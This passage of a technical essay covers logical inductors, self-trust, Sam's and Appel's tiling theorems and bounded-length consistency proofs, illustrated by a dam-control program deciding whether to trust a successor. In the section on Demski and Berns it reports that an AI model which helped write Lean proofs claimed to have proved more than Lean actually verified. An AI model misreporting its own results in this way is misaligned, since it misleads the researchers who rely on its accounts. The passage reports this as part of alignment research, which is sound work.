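Lin therefore adds *stability*, the requirement that a method never give up the true answer once it has reached it. Suppose a method answers no after k black ravens. In any world where the first white raven comes later, that answer is already true, so a stable method has to keep giving it. But the first white raven may come arbitrarily late, so the method must keep answering no however many black ravens it sees. If all ravens are black, it never reaches the truth. A method that is both convergent and stable can therefore never answer no when it has seen only black ravens, even after the first observation.

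This constraint on the short run comes from a standard that includes the long run. It doesn't show that "yes" is correct after ten ravens. It also doesn't require the inquirer to say "yes" that soon, because a method that suspends judgment for the first million black ravens can also be convergent and stable.

Lin (2022) argues more generally in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* that the best methods for a problem must at least meet the highest standard of convergence that any method can meet. Lin applies this to a harder version of the problem, in which a white raven may exist that the inquirer would never observe. No method can then find the truth in every world, but some weaker standards remain achievable, and one of them still selects induction. By the same reasoning, lacking a computable deadline for all sentences is not a fault specific to logical inductors.

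The dam program can use this standard tonight to reject a rule that trusts a successor forever after 100 good nights. If the successor started to fail on night 101, the rule would never correct itself, so the program can reject it without knowing any N. But rejecting this rule doesn't show how accurate the remaining methods are tonight.

Lin's stronger argument, which relies on stability, doesn't carry over to logical inductors as Garrabrant and colleagues define them. They do prove a theorem about keeping knowledge, which applies when the limiting prices of a sequence of sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern. In that case, the largest departure from the pattern in the nth sentence's price, on day n or any later day, tends to zero as n grows. But this is again a guarantee in the limit, and Lin's argument needs a condition that holds at every stage. An uncertain reasoner probably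 couldn't meet strict stability anyway, since genuine evidence sometimes lowers the probability of a true sentence. For statistical problems, Lin mentions a milder condition due to Konstantin Genin, under which the chance of finding the truth never drops too much as the sample grows. A similar condition on prices might constrain an inductor on particular days.

### Estimating one's own distance from the limit

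The program could also try to judge for itself how close it is to convergence. A logical inductor has prices for sentences about its own later prices, so it may have prices for sentences about their limits too. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic satisfies two conditions for every sentence φ. Peano arithmetic should prove that the price of φ has a limit P∞(φ) between 0 and 1, and the inductor's expectation of this limit should approach its current price:

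Eₙ(P∞(φ)) ≈ Pₙ(φ)

The self-trust theorems don't imply this, because they concern prices on a specific later day, which a program can compute even if it can't compute the limit.

Garrabrant shows how an obvious candidate fails. The example adds a clause to the standard algorithm that sets all prices to zero forever if Peano arithmetic turns out to be inconsistent. The clause never takes effect, but it allows Peano arithmetic to prove that every price has a limit. The price of a trivially true sentence tends to 1, but Peano arithmetic can prove only that the limit is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The inductor's expectation of the limit therefore tends to the probability the inductor gives to consistency, which stays below 1 because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

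A commenter proposed a construction to satisfy both conditions, then marked a central paragraph of the proof as false. That paragraph assumed that Peano arithmetic can prove, for all but finitely many days, that the day's price is close to its limit. A proof that prices eventually settle isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the day by which they settle. The commenter then argued for a version that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. Given this, the inductor's expectations of its price on day f(n), of the limit and of today's price should all come to agree with today's price. The sketch doesn't separately justify the step from the later price to the limit, so it leaves Garrabrant's question unsettled.

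Even with a complete proof, the program would still need an expectation of the distance between its current price and the limit. Suppose a sentence concerns a digit of π that the program can't yet predict, and its price is 50 cents. The limit is either $0 or $1, so the expected limit is also 50 cents, but the price is 50 cents away from the actual limit in both cases.

That expectation would itself be one of tonight's beliefs, so it may be unreliable too. An expectation is an average of prices. If all prices are zero on the inductor's ruined day 23, the program would estimate its distance from the limit as zero, and so count as fully converged by its own estimate, on a day when its beliefs are useless. Its estimates of its own accuracy may become reliable after some day N′, but N′ is unknown, just as N is.

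Reichenbach described the same regress. He called an estimate a *blind posit* if we can't yet say how reliable it is. Further evidence may let us rate it, but the rating depends on a new blind posit one level up. He concluded that the whole system of knowledge is a blind posit. Moving up a level can still help if the new question can be answered sooner. For example, the program can check how well its past forecasts turned out, even though it may never be able to compare a price with its limit.

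### A record of settled questions

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about such records. These theorems extend their results on the average gap between prices and truth values to portfolios of shares. Let the portfolio Aₙ contain one share of "the successor would keep the water in its safe range on night n", minus one share of the same claim about the current version. Its value is 1, 0 or −1, and its price is the advantage the program expects from the successor that night.

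The theorems require an efficient procedure for writing down the portfolios, which may depend continuously on the prices, and a fixed limit on their size. The theory must also *determine* each portfolio's value, meaning that Aₙ is worth the same amount, Val(Aₙ), under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theory. Each day gets a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, which may also depend continuously on prices, and the weights must add up to infinity. The bias of the record up to day n is then

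Bₙ = [w₁(P₁(A₁) − Val(A₁)) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(Aₙ) − Val(Aₙ))] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The theorem on *recurring unbiasedness* guarantees that Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to zero. The theorem on *unbiasedness from feedback* guarantees that Bₙ converges to zero, but it only allows weight on a sparse sequence of days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, where f is an increasing deferral function. The value of the portfolio from each of these days must be computable in time roughly proportional to the number of the next day in the sequence.

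The program can use the weights to choose which nights to check. For example, it can give full weight to nights when it priced the successor's advantage above 20 cents, none to nights below 10 cents, and intermediate weights in between. If the bias on this selection tends to zero, the successor's average advantage on those nights comes to match what the program predicted. Checking high and low prices separately can also reveal errors that cancel in the full record.

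If a question is never settled, we can't calculate how far off its price was. The price of a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes approaches some number strictly between 0 and 1, but we never learn whether 30 cents was too much. Some sentences about the inductor's own limiting prices are of this kind, so we can't use its track record to test all of its beliefs about its own convergence.

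The answers also have to arrive in time. A trader can profit from a bias only by learning its direction from past outcomes, and if these come late, the prices can stay biased in the same direction for a long time before any trader can respond. The same delays hold up the record. If working out what the slower successor would have done on night n takes until day 1000^n, the record contains only two completed entries by day 1,000,000.

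Both theorems are about the limit, so neither guarantees that the program has a good record by tonight. But with further assumptions, the record itself can support a finite-time guarantee. Suppose the program has 1,000 settled forecasts with errors between 0 and 1, and these are independent draws from one unchanging source. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that the chance of their average error differing from the source's true average by 0.05 or more is less than 1.4%. This bound applies without waiting for a limit, but logical induction doesn't guarantee independence, and a hidden feature of the successor that affects many decisions would violate it. The program also has to assume that tonight's question comes from the same source as the earlier ones, although it may never have faced a real handover before. Even then, it has bounded only an average.

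### Acting without a judgment of accuracy

Reichenbach answered by treating an estimate as a wager. Someone who acts on a wager has to establish only that no better one is available, not that it is accurate. If the dam program estimates that the water will stay in its safe range for 0.7 of the year under the successor and 0.6 under the current version, it should hand over control of the gates. The sceptic's argument is no reason to keep control, because both estimates come from the same market and the 0.6 has no better guarantee than the 0.7. Refusing to decide has the same effect as choosing to leave the current version in charge.

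This is a good reply to someone who thinks that doubt favours doing nothing. It works best for a reasoner with coherent probabilities, whose expectations already include its doubts about each outcome. A logical inductor's prices need not be coherent on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an inductor that, on day 17, prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second gives φ a probability of 1,200% if ψ is true. With prices like these, the program might favour the handover when it estimates the successor's performance directly and oppose it when it adds up the same performance from separate cases, so the advice to act on its estimates doesn't settle what it should do.

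Nor does the reply help the dam's owner, who has different estimates and has to decide how far to rely on the program's.

### One inductor judging another

In the mentor profile *Abram Demski*, Demski describes a model of this second kind of trust. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents progress in AI, and the question is when one should trust the other. Working on this model in 2026, Demski and Anson Berns translated philosophical results about when to defer to someone else's probabilities into the setting of logical induction and obtained an abstract criterion of trustworthiness. They then examined whether specific proposals meet it, with Berns looking mainly for negative results and Demski for positive ones.

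AI models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.8, helped develop the results and wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs, or even the Lean statements of the theorems, when releasing the project's notes. Demski had instead questioned the AI about what the proofs covered and worked through the arguments in ordinary mathematical form. These checks had already revealed several large gaps between what the AI claimed to have proved and what Lean had verified, and Demski expected to find more. Lean ensures that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but people still have to check that the theorem's English summary describes it accurately and that the assumptions are reasonable.

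The released material consists of AI chats, summaries and recorded meetings. Demski announced no finite-time guarantee with it and planned to write up the results after checking them personally. A finite-time guarantee would need to assume more than that both reasoners are logical inductors, because their prices on the first n days could be arbitrary, as on day 23. No theorem about all pairs of logical inductors can therefore limit how badly one misjudges the other on day n. A bound for that day would have to use facts about how these two reasoners compute their prices or what they have already learned.

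## Trust over many steps and the accumulation of error

So far the dam program has had only one handover to judge, but running the gates for a year takes 365 nightly decisions. Tonight the program could commit to a fixed timetable for all of them. It will prefer to decide each night only if it expects its later decisions to do at least as well as the timetable. Each night adds a step to that expectation, and small errors at each step can add up to a large one over the year.

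In 2018 Alex Appel wrote up a theorem about this situation and credited it to "Sam". Demski examined the theorem's main assumption later that year in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018). Under that assumption, a logical inductor comes to prefer its own choices to those of any timetable, but only for a fixed number of nights.

### A theorem for a fixed number of nights

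Suppose the program makes one choice each night, 1 to open the gates or 0 to keep them shut. A utility function U gives every infinite sequence of choices a value between 0 and 1. The theorem requires U to be computable and continuous. Continuity means that the first t choices fix the utility to within some amount δ(t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. For example, U could be the weighted share of nights on which the water stays in its safe range, with each night weighted 1% less than the one before. All the nights after the thousandth together carry about 0.004% of the total weight.

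With such a function, the differences in utility between plans shrink toward zero. By night 1,000 no choice can change U by more than about 0.00004, so a guarantee that the program's own plan is as good as any other in the limit would be true but useless. The theorem therefore rescales utility by how much the remaining choices can still change U. The program's own sequence of choices scores 1/2, and every alternative scores between 0 and 1. If the remaining choices can change U by at most 0.002 in either direction, a plan that gains 0.0004 over the program's own scores 0.6.

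The program evaluates a plan by plugging its actions into U. It could instead compute the expected utility conditional on taking those actions, but that requires dividing by the probability of taking them. If each of ten choices has a probability of 1/2, the whole sequence has a probability of 1/1,024. Dividing by this turns an error of 0.001 into an error of more than 1, which is larger than the whole utility scale.

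The theorem also uses a modified logical induction algorithm that gives traders a list of the program's past actions. The number of possible pasts doubles every night. Without the list, a polynomial-time trader might be unable to work out which one happened, and so could not write down the sentence it should bet on.

Each night the program compares two expectations of rescaled utility, one for opening the gates and one for keeping them shut, with its own choices from then on in both cases. It takes the action with the higher expectation. Its rival is a *timetable* B, an efficiently computable algorithm that gives an action for each night without looking at the river or at market prices. Let Vₜ(k) be the rescaled utility that the program expects on night t if it follows B for k nights and then goes back to choosing for itself. The theorem concludes that, for a constant c,

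Vₜ(0) ≳ Vₜ(k) for every k up to c

The sign ≳ means that the right-hand side may exceed the left, but only by an amount that tends to zero as t grows.

The main assumption is that the program comes to expect the same utility from "whatever I choose tonight" as from the specific action it chooses. This must also hold when the calculation replaces up to c of the program's most recent actions with different ones. The program can then judge its next choice correctly even in a situation that a timetable led to.

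The assumption can fail. In an example that abramdemski discusses, an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move first. Its move always earns 0, and the other move would always have earned 1. The agent learns this by plugging the other move into the utility function afterwards. As a result, it ends up choosing unpredictably and valuing each move at 1/2, although it knows that making a move earns 0. The gap between the 1/2 it expects and the 0 it earns does not shrink with time. If the agent could decline to play and receive a sure 1/4, it would keep playing because it values each move at 1/2, and it would earn nothing.

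An agent that always predicts its own choice correctly would satisfy the assumption, but abramdemski points out that designers cannot require this, because some environments make the choice unpredictable. For example, someone might pay an agent more for taking an action it thought it was less likely to take. A designer could instead make the agent's estimate of each action's utility match the utility it would expect after learning that it had taken that action. This would make causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an action by its effects, agree with evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an action by what taking it indicates.

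Even when the assumption holds, the conclusion is narrower than tiling. It compares sequences of actions, regardless of whether any of those actions rewrites the program. abramdemski gives the case of an agent whose payoff depends on what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. Such an agent may still want to rewrite itself even when the theorem's assumptions hold. The rivals are also weak. They exclude the version of the dam program that computes a thousand times longer, which is not a timetable because its choices depend on calculations that the present version cannot carry out in time.

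### The proof and its approximations

The proof first shows that the program does not expect to do better by following timetable B for one night, and then extends the comparison one night at a time. Suppose the program followed B for k nights and then chose for itself on night t + k. It would take the action it then estimated to be best, so letting B choose that night too could not look like an improvement. Because the program trusts its later estimates, following B for that extra night should not look like an improvement tonight either.

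The table gives the steps of Appel's proof.

| Step | What changes | Reason | How it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Whatever I choose tonight" becomes the action chosen | Main assumption | In the limit |
| 2 | The program's action becomes B's action | The program takes the action that looks best | Exactly |
| 3 | B's action becomes "whatever B chooses" | The two are provably equal, and B is quick to run | In the limit |
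| 4 | Tonight's estimate becomes tonight's expectation of the estimate on night t + k | Self-trust | In the limit |
| 5 | The program's choice on night t + k becomes a separate item | The two descriptions are provably equal | In the limit |
| 6 | "Whatever B chooses" becomes B's k actions, written out | B is quick to run | In the limit |
| 7 | "Whatever I choose on night t + k" becomes the action chosen then | Main assumption, with k past actions overwritten | In the limit |
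| 8 | That action becomes B's action for night t + k | The program takes the action that looks best then | Exactly on night t + k, in the limit tonight |
| 9 | B's k + 1 actions become "whatever B chooses" | B is quick to run | In the limit |
| 10 | The expected later estimate becomes tonight's estimate | Self-trust | In the limit |

Steps 1 to 3 cover the first night, and each further night repeats steps 4 to 10. A comparison over ten nights therefore uses 2 + 9 × 7 = 65 relations that hold only in the limit. If each were accurate to within 0.001 on night t, the timetable could look better than the program's own choices by at most 0.065, but the theorem doesn't provide such a figure for any night.

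### Where the proof uses a rate

Step 7 replaces one future estimate with another. Let X be the value the program will give on night t + k to "whatever I choose", and Y the value it will give to the action it then chooses. By assumption, X − Y tends to zero as t grows. But the proof needs tonight's expectations of X and Y to agree, and both values are still unknown tonight.

Appel fills this gap with a theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues. If an inequality between efficiently described quantities holds every day, a logical inductor's expectations satisfy it in the limit. Appel therefore looks for a sequence Zₜ that tends to zero, is quick to compute and is never smaller than the difference between X and Y. Tonight's expectation of that difference is then at most Zₜ plus an error that tends to zero.

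Step 5 needs the same kind of bound because, although its two quantities are provably equal, the program's later estimates of them agree only in the limit. Appel proposes 1/t, because a trader could make unlimited money if the estimates came together more slowly, but adds that this argument has not been checked very rigorously. The argument has a gap, because the estimates could differ by 1.5/t on nights 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and agree on all other nights. They would then differ by more than 1/t infinitely often, but a trader who bought one share of the cheaper quantity and sold one share of the more expensive one each time would earn only 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 1.5 dollars in total. Trading more shares each time would put more and more money at risk until the deductive process confirmed that the quantities are equal.

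In step 7, the equality holds only by assumption, so Appel saw no clear way for a trader to profit. The theorem therefore also assumes that all the equalities in the main assumption converge at least as fast as some efficiently computable function. The proof does not show that a logical inductor meets this requirement.

The limiting result probably doesn't need the rate. For any constant tolerance, such as 0.01, the difference between X and Y stays below that tolerance from some night on, and a constant is trivial to compute. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues then bounds tonight's expected difference by the same tolerance in the limit. Since this works for every tolerance, the expected difference tends to zero.

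We need a rate to say how large the error is on night 1,000, or to add up a growing number of errors. Even if we know Zₜ, we can't say how large the error is on night 1,000, because tonight's expectation respects the bound only up to a further error with no known rate.

### Adding up the errors

Let eⱼ(t) be the most by which the proof can go wrong on night t when it extends the comparison from j nights to j + 1. Chaining the steps together gives

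Vₜ(0) ≥ Vₜ(k) − [e₀(t) + e₁(t) + … + eₖ₋₁(t)]

If each of these errors is at most 1/t, then on night 1,000 the errors from ten nights of trust add up to at most 0.01 on the rescaled utility. Over 500 nights they can add up to 1/2, and the inequality no longer rules anything out, because the program's own choices score 1/2 and no timetable can score more than 1.

The table compares this case with slower and faster rates.

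| Error per added night | Cost of 10 nights on night 1,000 | Cost of 1,000 nights on night 1,000 | Cost of 1,000,000 nights on night 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ln(ln t) | 5.2 | 517 | about 381,000 |
| 1/√t | 0.32 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1/t | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/t² | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

All four rates tend to zero and are efficiently computable to any accuracy the proof might need, so Sam's theorem allows any of them. Over a horizon of t nights, only the last gives a total error that falls with time. If every error on night t is at most r(t), then h(t) · r(t) must tend to zero for a horizon of h(t) nights. With errors of 1/t, the program could extend its trust over about √t nights, because the total would then be 1/√t.

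The program will make some of these estimates later, when it may be more accurate, but their errors can still add up. If the error for each future night s were 1/s, the errors over the thousand nights starting at night 1,000 would total about 0.69. Steps 4 and 10 also depend on tonight's beliefs, which don't become more accurate just because they are about a later night.

### Why the horizon cannot simply grow

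A block of c actions can take 2ᶜ forms, and the main assumption requires an equality for each, or 1,024 equalities when c is 10. If c is fixed, there are finitely many equalities, and each is accurate enough from some night on, so all of them are accurate enough from the latest of those nights on. If c grows with t, new equalities keep being added, and there may be no night from which all of them are accurate enough.

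For any one timetable, the proof uses only the pasts that timetable would have produced, so it needs far fewer than 2ᶜ equalities, but their number still grows with the horizon. Appel considers a case where one equality joins the list each day and the tth takes 2ᵗ days to become accurate. On day 1,000, only nine of the 1,000 equalities are accurate. Every equality converges, but the equalities on the list are never all accurate on the same day.

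Appel compares the program to a swimmer whose best plan is to reach a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer firmly believes that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but doesn't fully trust their later self to continue at every stroke, and so stays on land, which is worse. The plan to keep swimming represents the timetable, and the receding island represents a goal that requires a longer and longer run of correct choices. If the swimmer had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up at each stroke, they would complete 1,000 strokes only about 37% of the time.

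Whether the program needs a growing horizon depends on how U weighs later nights. If each night counts 1% less than the one before, the nights more than 300 ahead always carry about 5% of the remaining weight. A theorem with c = 300 then covers the other 95%, although the night by which 2³⁰⁰ equalities are accurate could be extremely late. If instead all the nights after night t have a combined weight of 1/t, the program must look 19,000 nights ahead on night 1,000 and 38,000 nights ahead on night 2,000 to leave out only 5% of the remaining weight. With an error of 1/t for each added night, the errors over a horizon of 19t nights add up to 19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

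Memory also limits the horizon. Suppose the program records only its last 30 actions and describes everything earlier as "what I chose". If it considers following a timetable for 40 nights, it can predict that by the end it will have lost the record of the first ten. Its later self would then assume that it had made those ten choices itself, and would estimate the value of a different past. Appel finds that the proof then covers only about as many nights as the record does, however large c is. Appel also lists poor estimates of actions the agent never tries as an obstacle to tiling, and these errors matter most for an agent that has never rewritten its own code.

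### An attempt at tiling one night at a time

Later in 2018, in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, Appel tried to avoid long chains of reasoning. On each night n, the agent chooses an action and the program that will run on the next night. A *maximiser* picks the pair with the highest expected utility, given that it takes that action. Appel argues that under four conditions a maximiser always chooses another maximiser as its successor. Unlike Sam's theorem, this result is directly about self-modification.

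| Condition | What it requires | Does a logical inductor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the value of one's own choice | "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the action the agent takes | Probably in the limit |
| A fair environment | Learning that the maximiser takes an action doesn't change the expected utility of that action and what follows | Depends on the environment |
| Copying rivals | The next night's agent can compute what each rival program would do, and can choose the same action and successor | Depends on the agent's design and computing time |
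| Conditional trust | Given tonight's action, the agent expects the same utility as it expects its next estimate to be | Uncertain, and at best in the limit |

Appel explains copying with an imagined environment that rewards a dance. The agent is not quite sure of the steps, but another program can perform them correctly. If the agent cannot work out that program's next move, it has a reason to turn itself into the program. Otherwise, it makes the same move and keeps its own way of deciding. The present agent doesn't need to predict the move, as long as its successor will be able to compute it. This condition fits the Vingean principle better than Sam's theorem does, because the theorem requires the present agent to write out the timetable's actions.

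The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some rival looks strictly better than a maximiser as a successor. On the next night, a maximiser could compute the rival's action, then copy it and the rival's choice of successor, so it would choose something at least as good by its own estimates that night. The present agent can prove this in advance, and conditional trust carries the comparison back to its present estimates. The rival therefore cannot look strictly better. If the agent breaks ties in favour of maximisers, it keeps choosing them forever.

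Conditional trust caused most of the discussion below the post. Let φ be the statement that the agent takes a certain action on night n − 1. The condition is

Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(U) | φ) = Eₙ₋₁(U | φ)

Appel calls it "emphatically false in general", but considers it very plausible when the agent on night n is sure to give φ a probability of 1 if and only if φ is true. To see why this condition matters, suppose U is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. If the agent on night n still gives φ a probability of 50%, it expects a utility of 0.5 (the left-hand side), while the agent on night n − 1 expects 1 given φ (the right-hand side). If the later agent is 99% sure of φ, the two sides still differ by 0.01.

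A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of true sentences that its theory can neither prove nor refute. Appel replied that φ describes the agent's own action, so the theory will eventually settle it. The commenter answered that the proof needs φ to be settled on day n, not just eventually. Appel agreed that the proof assumes such fast feedback, and later reported becoming less confident in conditional trust for all conditions.

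The commenter also proposed a weaker condition, Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(U | φ)) = Eₙ₋₁(U | φ), in which the later agent conditions on φ as well. Appel rejected it because the proof assumes φ is true and so depends on what the later agent will expect in that case, while the weaker condition also averages over cases where φ is false.

The proof also conflicts with *exploration*, which means occasionally taking an action that does not look best in order to learn about it. An agent that never explores may have no sound estimate of what happens if it takes an unusual action, but an agent that explores is not always a maximiser, so the proof fails. Making exploration rarer over time doesn't remove the conflict, because the relevant theorems on logical induction require the exploration probabilities to add up to infinity. They do if the agent explores on night n with probability 1/n. At that rate, if the decisions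 to explore are independent, the chance that the agent doesn't explore at all from night 1,001 through night 2,000 is exactly one half.

abramdemski calls the result "very preliminary", and Appel was dissatisfied with it because it relies on exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit. Appel did find it promising that the proof looks just one night ahead, since this might keep errors from compounding. However, a small error can break the argument at any single handover. Suppose a rival makes the same choices as a maximiser, so the two are exactly tied. With an error of 0.001 in the estimates, the rival can come out slightly ahead. The agent seems to lose almost nothing by choosing it, but the rival may not be a maximiser, and the theorem doesn't restrict what a rival chooses next. Even if every agent in the chain accepted only successors that were worse by at most 0.001,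 a thousand handovers could still cost 1.

### What a growing horizon would require

Extending Sam's theorem to h(t) nights would require a single bound r(t) on all the errors that the proof uses on night t, with h(t) · r(t) tending to zero. Even showing that the errors tend to zero uniformly is not enough, since t errors of 1/√t add up to √t. The agent's memory would also have to reach back over the whole horizon, and the main assumption would have to hold for all the altered pasts that come up along the way.

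Since the logical induction criterion gives no bound for a given night, r(t) would have to come from a particular algorithm or from further assumptions about the environment. Suppose the dam program's self-trust must hold for 365 nights with a total error of at most 0.05. Each added night can then contribute at most about 0.00014. If the program knew that its error on night t never exceeded 1/t, it could meet this requirement from night 7,300, after about 20 years of operation.

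A different proof might not need such small errors. The sum is an upper bound on the error in the step-by-step argument, and the program's actual misjudgment may be much smaller. The final comparison involves only Vₜ(0) and Vₜ(k), so an argument that related these two expectations directly would have no chain of errors to add up. The program would then need a way to compare its own choices with the timetable's over the whole period at once, rather than night by night. In the updateless setting of Demski and colleagues, where an agent chooses its whole policy in advance, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* still adds up errors along a chain, but requires them to vanish only on average.

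## Proofs of bounded length about a successor's proofs

Errors add up along a chain of successors when each step of the argument holds only approximately. If the dam program could instead prove tonight that every action its successor proves safe really is safe, it could repeat the reasoning over a thousand handovers without accumulating error. The Löbian obstacle rules this out for a successor whose proofs may have any length. But a successor that has to decide every night can write proofs only up to some length, and a theory can prove exact statements about proofs within that limit.

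### Trust up to a given length

Let both versions of the dam program reason in the same consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic. Con(n) is the statement that no proof in T of n or fewer symbols derives a contradiction. *Bounded reflection* for a sentence φ is the statement that if T proves φ in n or fewer symbols, then φ.

T proves Con(n) for each n. Only finitely many strings have n or fewer symbols, so a program can check that none of them proves a contradiction, and T can reproduce the check. T also proves every instance of bounded reflection. If φ has a proof of n or fewer symbols, T proves φ and therefore the conditional. If φ has no such proof, T can check every string of n or fewer symbols and refute the antecedent, which also proves the conditional.

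T proves Con(1), Con(2), Con(3) and so on, but it can't prove the general statement "for every n, Con(n)". That statement amounts to T's own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of it in T.

When a computation can check the successor's claims, the predecessor needs to assume little more than Con(n). Suppose the successor proves in n symbols that an action will keep the water below its mark, but the claim is false. Running the river model would expose the error, and the run would yield a disproof in T of m symbols. The proof and disproof together would form a contradiction of roughly n + m symbols, so Con(k), for k slightly larger than n + m, guarantees that the claim is true.

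### How long the proofs have to be

Checking every string takes far too long. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, the number of strings to check for Con(1,000,000) is more than 20^1,000,000, which has about 1.3 million digits. In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of Con(n), of length at most polynomial in n. He also proved that, for some ε > 0, every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols.

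*Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) streamlines that argument. Let h(m) be the number of symbols T needs to prove that a given proof of m symbols exists. Choose m so that h(m) = k, and construct a sentence A equivalent to "T does not prove A within m symbols". If T proved A within m symbols, it could also prove within k symbols that this proof exists. But A implies that no such proof exists, so T would have a contradiction of about k symbols. Since Con(k) is true, T does not prove A within m symbols.

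This reasoning can be formalized in T in a few lines, so T has a short proof of "if Con(k), then A". Combining that proof with a proof of Con(k) of at most m symbols would give a proof of A of about the same length. We have just seen that A has no such proof, so every proof of Con(k) has more than about m symbols.

The strength of the bound depends on h. If h(m) = m², then m is the square root of k, and a proof of Con(1,000,000) has at least about 1,000 symbols. In 1979 Friedman assumed squaring and applied it twice, which gave the fourth root of k, or about 32 symbols. Friedman now expects h(m) to be close to m, perhaps with a logarithmic factor, which would bring the bound close to k itself. (The argument ignores small terms and constant factors, so these figures only illustrate how the bound scales.)

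Pavel Pudlák answered Friedman's question in 1986 by showing that polynomial length is enough for many theories. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) explains the method. T cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but for each depth d it can define truth for sentences whose logical operations are nested at most d deep. A proof of n symbols contains no sentence deeper than n. T can show that its axioms up to that depth are true, that each rule of inference preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. So no proof of n or fewer symbols ends in 0 = 1. The same construction proves bounded reflection for any φ, because if every line of a short proof is true, so is its last line.

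In 1987 Pudlák brought the two bounds close together. T can turn any n-symbol proof of a contradiction into one whose depth is about √n, and a truth definition for depth d takes about d² symbols, so the total number of symbols is proportional to n. This result is for a calculus in which a proof can name an object after showing that such an object exists.

| Result | Length of the shortest T-proof of Con(n) | Theories |
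|---|---|---|
| Checking every string | at most exponential in n | any consistent theory with enough arithmetic |
| Friedman, 1979 | at least n^ε for some ε > 0 | sufficiently strong theories |
| Pudlák, 1986 | at most a polynomial in n | many finitely axiomatised theories, Peano arithmetic, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory |
| Pudlák, 1987 | at least a constant times n/(log n)², at most a constant times n | finitely axiomatised theories that can code sequences, in the calculus with names |

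The lower bounds imply that T has no single proof that Con(n) holds for every n. Suppose it had one, of N symbols. T could then prove Con(n) for any particular n by substituting the number, which adds only a small multiple of the number of binary digits in n. A million has 20 binary digits and a trillion has 40, so the proof of Con(1,000,000) would take N symbols plus a small multiple of 20, and the proof of Con(1,000,000,000,000) would take N plus a small multiple of 40. For large enough n, these proofs would be shorter than n^ε, contradicting Friedman's bound. As Pudlák (2016) points out in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, this is a roundabout proof of Gödel's second theorem. Friedman's bound does allow a separate proof of Con(n) for each n, as long as the lengths of the proofs grow fast enough.

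T does have a short proof that it proves Con(n). Pudlák's argument is that either T is inconsistent and proves everything, or T is consistent and proves Con(n) by checking all the short strings. T can formalise this argument in about log n symbols, far fewer than it needs to prove Con(n) itself. A predecessor with one extra axiom, stating that T is consistent, can prove Con(n) in about log n symbols. But its successor would have to do without the axiom, which brings back the descending chain of theories.

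### Successors with a stronger theory

A successor might also adopt a stronger theory than its predecessor's. Suppose the successor's theory T proves the consistency of the predecessor's theory S. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial in n bounds the length of S's shortest proof that T cannot prove a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. This conjecture implies that P ≠ NP (that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve), so proving it would be a major result. *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes the question as wide open.

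There are exceptions when T is only slightly stronger than S. Pavel Hrubeš used a self-referential sentence to construct a stronger theory whose bounded consistency has polynomial-length proofs in S. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example, in which T is Peano arithmetic plus a weakened statement of its consistency.

If the conjecture is true, such proofs may also offer little reassurance. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes someone who accepts only a weak system and is deciding whether to search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Any proof this person could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. A dam program that used a trillion symbols to prove that its successor's proofs of up to a thousand symbols are reliable would be in a similar position.

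Composition is easier. Pudlák shows that if R has polynomial-length proofs of S's bounded consistency, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. A contradiction in T, combined with S's proof that there is none, would give a somewhat longer contradiction in S, so R only has to rule out those. Proof length stays polynomial for any fixed number of links, but if each link squares the length, the exponent doubles with each link, reaching 4 after two links and 1,024 after ten.

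### What a logical inductor believes about the same statements

A logical inductor over T comes to believe the same statements without proofs. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues mentioned earlier is that, for every computable function f,

Pₙ(Con(f(n))) ≈ 1

Each sentence Con(f(n)) is a theorem, and it is easy to write down because it can contain a program for f instead of the digits of f(n). The result follows from the theorem that the prices of the theorems in such a sequence tend to one dollar.

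In effect, an inductor can trust T on day n for proofs too long for anyone to check. If f(n) = 2ⁿ and proofs of Con(k) need at least √k symbols, then the sentence for day 100, Con(2¹⁰⁰), has no proof shorter than 2⁵⁰ symbols. The standard deductive process therefore cannot list it before day 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. But the theorem allows the inductor to assign that sentence a probability of only 0.1 on day 100. A proof in T would be extremely long, but it would remove this doubt.

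Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem and its extension to stronger consistent theories unimpressive on their own, because an algorithm could satisfy both by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. Unlike such an algorithm, an inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories. Given an efficiently computable sequence of them, its price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to one dollar, even if the shortest contradictions are very long. This could protect a dam program from successors that reason in inconsistent theories, though again only from some unknown day on.

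### Löb's theorem with limits on length

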